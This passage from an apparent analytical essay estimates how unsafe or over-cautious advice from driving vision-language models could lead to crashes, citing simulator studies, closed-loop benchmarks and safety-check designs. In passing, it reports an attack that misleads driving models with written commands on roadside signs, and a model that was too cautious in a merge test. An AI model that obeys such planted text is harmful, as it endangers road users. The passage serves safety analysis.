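Others follow wrong advice even when they can see the road. Uswitch's *Three quarters (78%) of drivers in England and Wales now use satnavs* (2017) describes a survey in which 18% said they had driven dangerously after wrong information from a satnav or smartphone, for example by going the wrong way down a one-way street. This evidence is weak because a price-comparison company collected the answers and respondents reported their own behaviour. The survey also can't show how often drivers obey wrong instructions, because it didn't count the ones they ignored.

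*Transparent systems, opaque results* measures compliance, though in a collision-avoidance task that apparently involved ships. Participants followed 76% of an automated aid's recommendations, correct and incorrect. They followed 82% of its correct recommendations to turn right but only 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, a move that went against the usual rules for avoiding collisions. They evidently compared the advice with what they already believed.

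If drivers do the same, those who have seen the pedestrian will usually ignore advice to "maintain speed". The advice is most dangerous when the driver hasn't seen the pedestrian, which is also when good advice would help most.

A lower base rate may make each remaining error more dangerous, because drivers learn to trust the system. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* found that drivers complied more often and more quickly with requests to take over the wheel when the system was reliable. It also warns that a proactive agent can encourage risky driving when the system is unreliable. Suppose drivers follow 20% of the unsafe advice from a model with a 5% base rate, but 60% from a model with a 2% base rate. They would act on unsafe advice in 1.0% of frames with the first model and 1.2% with the second.

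By contrast, a single over-cautious recommendation to brake may do little harm. In *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, another simulator study, more than two thirds of drivers took their foot off the accelerator after a false warning, but only 6.2% braked.

Repeated false alarms can make correct warnings useless. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, showed drivers short dashcam videos and measured how quickly they spotted hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and a beep half a second before it sped up responses by roughly 400 milliseconds. In the second, half of the videos contained no hazard and some beeps were false alarms. These beeps gave no measurable benefit, whether they were right 50% or 80% of the time. Participants recognised 93% of the hazards without help, so there was little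 room for improvement, and distracted drivers might benefit more.

On the road, false alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. If 1% of frames require braking, and a model recommends braking in 96% of those frames and 5% of the rest, about one in six of its braking recommendations is correct.

### A planner that can overrule the model

If a model's recommendation goes to a planner, other software can check it before the car acts on it. That software can easily reject "turn right" when radar or lidar detects a barrier on the right. If the check caught 99% of unsafe recommendations, the share of frames with unsafe recommendations would fall from 3.8% to 0.038%. The benefit would be smaller if the check missed the same pedestrians as the model, for example because both relied on the same camera.

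Mobileye, Intel's self-driving subsidiary, says it has such protection. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, asked the company about an attack that misleads driving VLMs with written commands on roadside signs. A representative said this would concern only a system that relied solely on a vision-language-action model for sensing and control. Mobileye says it combines several AI models with "mathematically provable safety guardrails". The company was making a claim about its own product in response to a question about a different kind of attack, and it gave no test results or error rate for benign driving.

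In Mobileye's design, a "Primary" component proposes a route, and a "Guardian" checks whether it is safe and feasible. If the Guardian rejects the route, the system considers a second one from a "Fallback" component. In the company's braking example, the camera, radar and lidar have these roles, and the system follows the decision that two of them support.

This is the same arithmetic as a majority vote over three frames. But errors are more likely to be independent between a camera and a radar than between two frames from the same camera, because the two sensors fail in different conditions.

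Safety checks are probably less useful against over-caution. Needless braking on an empty road doesn't break any rule about distance from obstacles, so a check that only detects collisions ahead would allow it.

An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car yet relies solely on a vision-language model to control it. That supports the view that the direct danger from these base rates is still mostly hypothetical, though an anonymous remark isn't conclusive evidence.

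### A car that carries out the advice

Closed-loop tests show what happens when nothing overrules the model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BENCH2ADVLM*, had four driving VLMs, including Dolphins and OmniDrive, drive 220 standard routes in CARLA. A second model converted their advice into steering, throttle and brake commands. It was either LLaMA-3-8B, a language model, or LLaVA-1.5-13B, a VLM, and it either generated the control values freely or chose from a fixed set. The results without added hazards, averaged over ten repetitions, were:

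| Driving model | Second model and method | Routes completed without violations | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | LLaMA, free values | 9.1% | 38.6 |
| Dolphins | LLaMA, fixed set | 10.0% | 34.3 |
| Dolphins | LLaVA, free values | 8.2% | 33.6 |
| Dolphins | LLaVA, fixed set | 2.7% | 34.2 |
| OmniDrive | LLaMA, free values | 10.7% | 43.5 |
| OmniDrive | LLaMA, fixed set | 13.0% | 42.4 |
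| OmniDrive | LLaVA, free values | 7.9% | 40.1 |
| OmniDrive | LLaVA, fixed set | 5.1% | 43.8 |

(As in the LMDrive tests, the driving score includes penalties for violations.)

Dolphins therefore failed on at least 90% of the routes, although its base rate in the Clemson scenes was 3.8%. Both results can be right, because one mistake is enough to fail a route. If each of 60 successive decisions had an independent 3.8% chance of causing a violation, only about 10% of routes would be free of violations. This estimate is close to the measured result only by coincidence, since many unsafe answers have no consequences and many violations have other causes.

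The second model is one of those causes. With Dolphins as the driving model throughout, the success rate varied almost fourfold depending on how the second model converted the advice. Feeding correct advice through the same conversion would show how many of the failures don't come from the driving model.

Vague advice is another cause. DriveLM, a driving model that shares its name with the question dataset, succeeded on 9.1% of the routes with one of these setups, and on 12.5% when Zhang and colleagues let it add a speed to instructions such as "keep going straight". A labelling rule could count "keep going straight" as safe even though the car's safety depends on its speed, which the answer doesn't mention.

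The models also ranked differently than they did at Clemson. OmniDrive had a higher driving score than Dolphins in all four setups, but its Omni-L version had the higher base rate of unsafe advice at Clemson. On small robot vehicles following a lane, OmniDrive averaged 82% and 86% on the two platforms, and Dolphins averaged 34% and 30%. The reversal isn't surprising, given how uncertain the Clemson base rates are, but it is a reason not to choose a model by its base rate alone.

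Average behaviour can also hide dangerous driving. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) tested language models on a simulated merge with another vehicle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept average gaps similar to those of human drivers but collided often. OpenAI's o3 kept larger safety margins and never collided, but it was too cautious in resolving conflicts with the other vehicle.

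A human supervisor may not be able to correct the car in time. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, put 32 drivers in a simulator with automation that controlled both speed and steering. When the automation failed in a curve, every driver's car crossed into the oncoming lane. When the car braked for no reason, 25 drivers failed to override it with the accelerator, although half of the participants had received information about the system like that in a car manual.

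These malfunctions didn't come from a VLM, but supervising one would be a similar task. The drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. In that time, a model that answers twice a second gives two or three more answers. Drivers may also not realise how unprepared they are. According to Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*, participants in a Macquarie University simulator study rated their awareness higher under automation but recognised hazards more slowly.

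### What a comparison with human crash rates would need

Human crash rates are usually given per mile, so comparing them with a rate per frame requires converting frames into distance. In a car travelling at 50 km/h, a model that answers twice a second gives 144 answers per kilometre. If 3.8% of them are unsafe, that is about 5.5 unsafe answers per kilometre, which cannot reasonably be counted as 5.5 crashes.

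For an advisory system, a conversion to crashes could look like this:

crashes per km = hazards per km × share of hazards with unsafe advice × share of that advice followed × share of those cases that end in a crash.

None of these four numbers is available for the Clemson models on real roads. For illustration, suppose a car meets one crossing pedestrian every five kilometres, the system uses the three-frame filter, drivers follow a tenth of the unsafe advice that gets through, and a tenth of those cases end in a crash. If the model's errors all come together, unsafe advice gets through in 3.8% of approaches, and there is one crash every 13,000 km. If the errors are independent, with the same base rate per frame, unsafe advice gets through in about 0.04% of approaches, and there is one crash every 1.2 million km.

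The first factor is exposure, or how often a car meets each kind of hazard. Researchers could estimate it from driving logs that record hazards such as pedestrian crossings and barriers close to the lane, along with speed and weather. They would need similar records for the human drivers, because crashes per mile on quiet motorways are a poor estimate of the rate on city streets.

A manufacturer could measure the second factor by running the model in ordinary cars and recording its advice without showing it to the driver or acting on it. A thousand hours at two answers a second would yield 7.2 million answers from real traffic. Reviewers could start with the moments when the driver braked and the model recommended maintaining speed, plus a random sample of the rest to catch hazards that both driver and model missed. This would still be an open-loop test, and it couldn't show whether drivers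 would have followed the advice.

Crash records could help with the last factor. Paula and colleagues describe a revised UN regulation, in force since October 2022, under which newly produced vehicles will store the activity of driver assistance systems for up to five seconds before a collision. If manufacturers also stored the model's advice, the record would cover about ten answers at two per second. But it wouldn't include the approaches where unsafe advice did no harm, so researchers would still need the logged mileage to calculate a rate.

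Severity weights would make the comparison fairer, because a scrape against a barrier shouldn't count the same as a collision with a pedestrian. At the crosswalk, one option is to weight each approach by the square of the car's arrival speed, since impact energy grows with that square. In the table of late braking, arriving at 20 km/h would then count about six to seven times as much as arriving at 8 km/h, and an approach where the car stops in time would count as zero, however many early answers were wrong.
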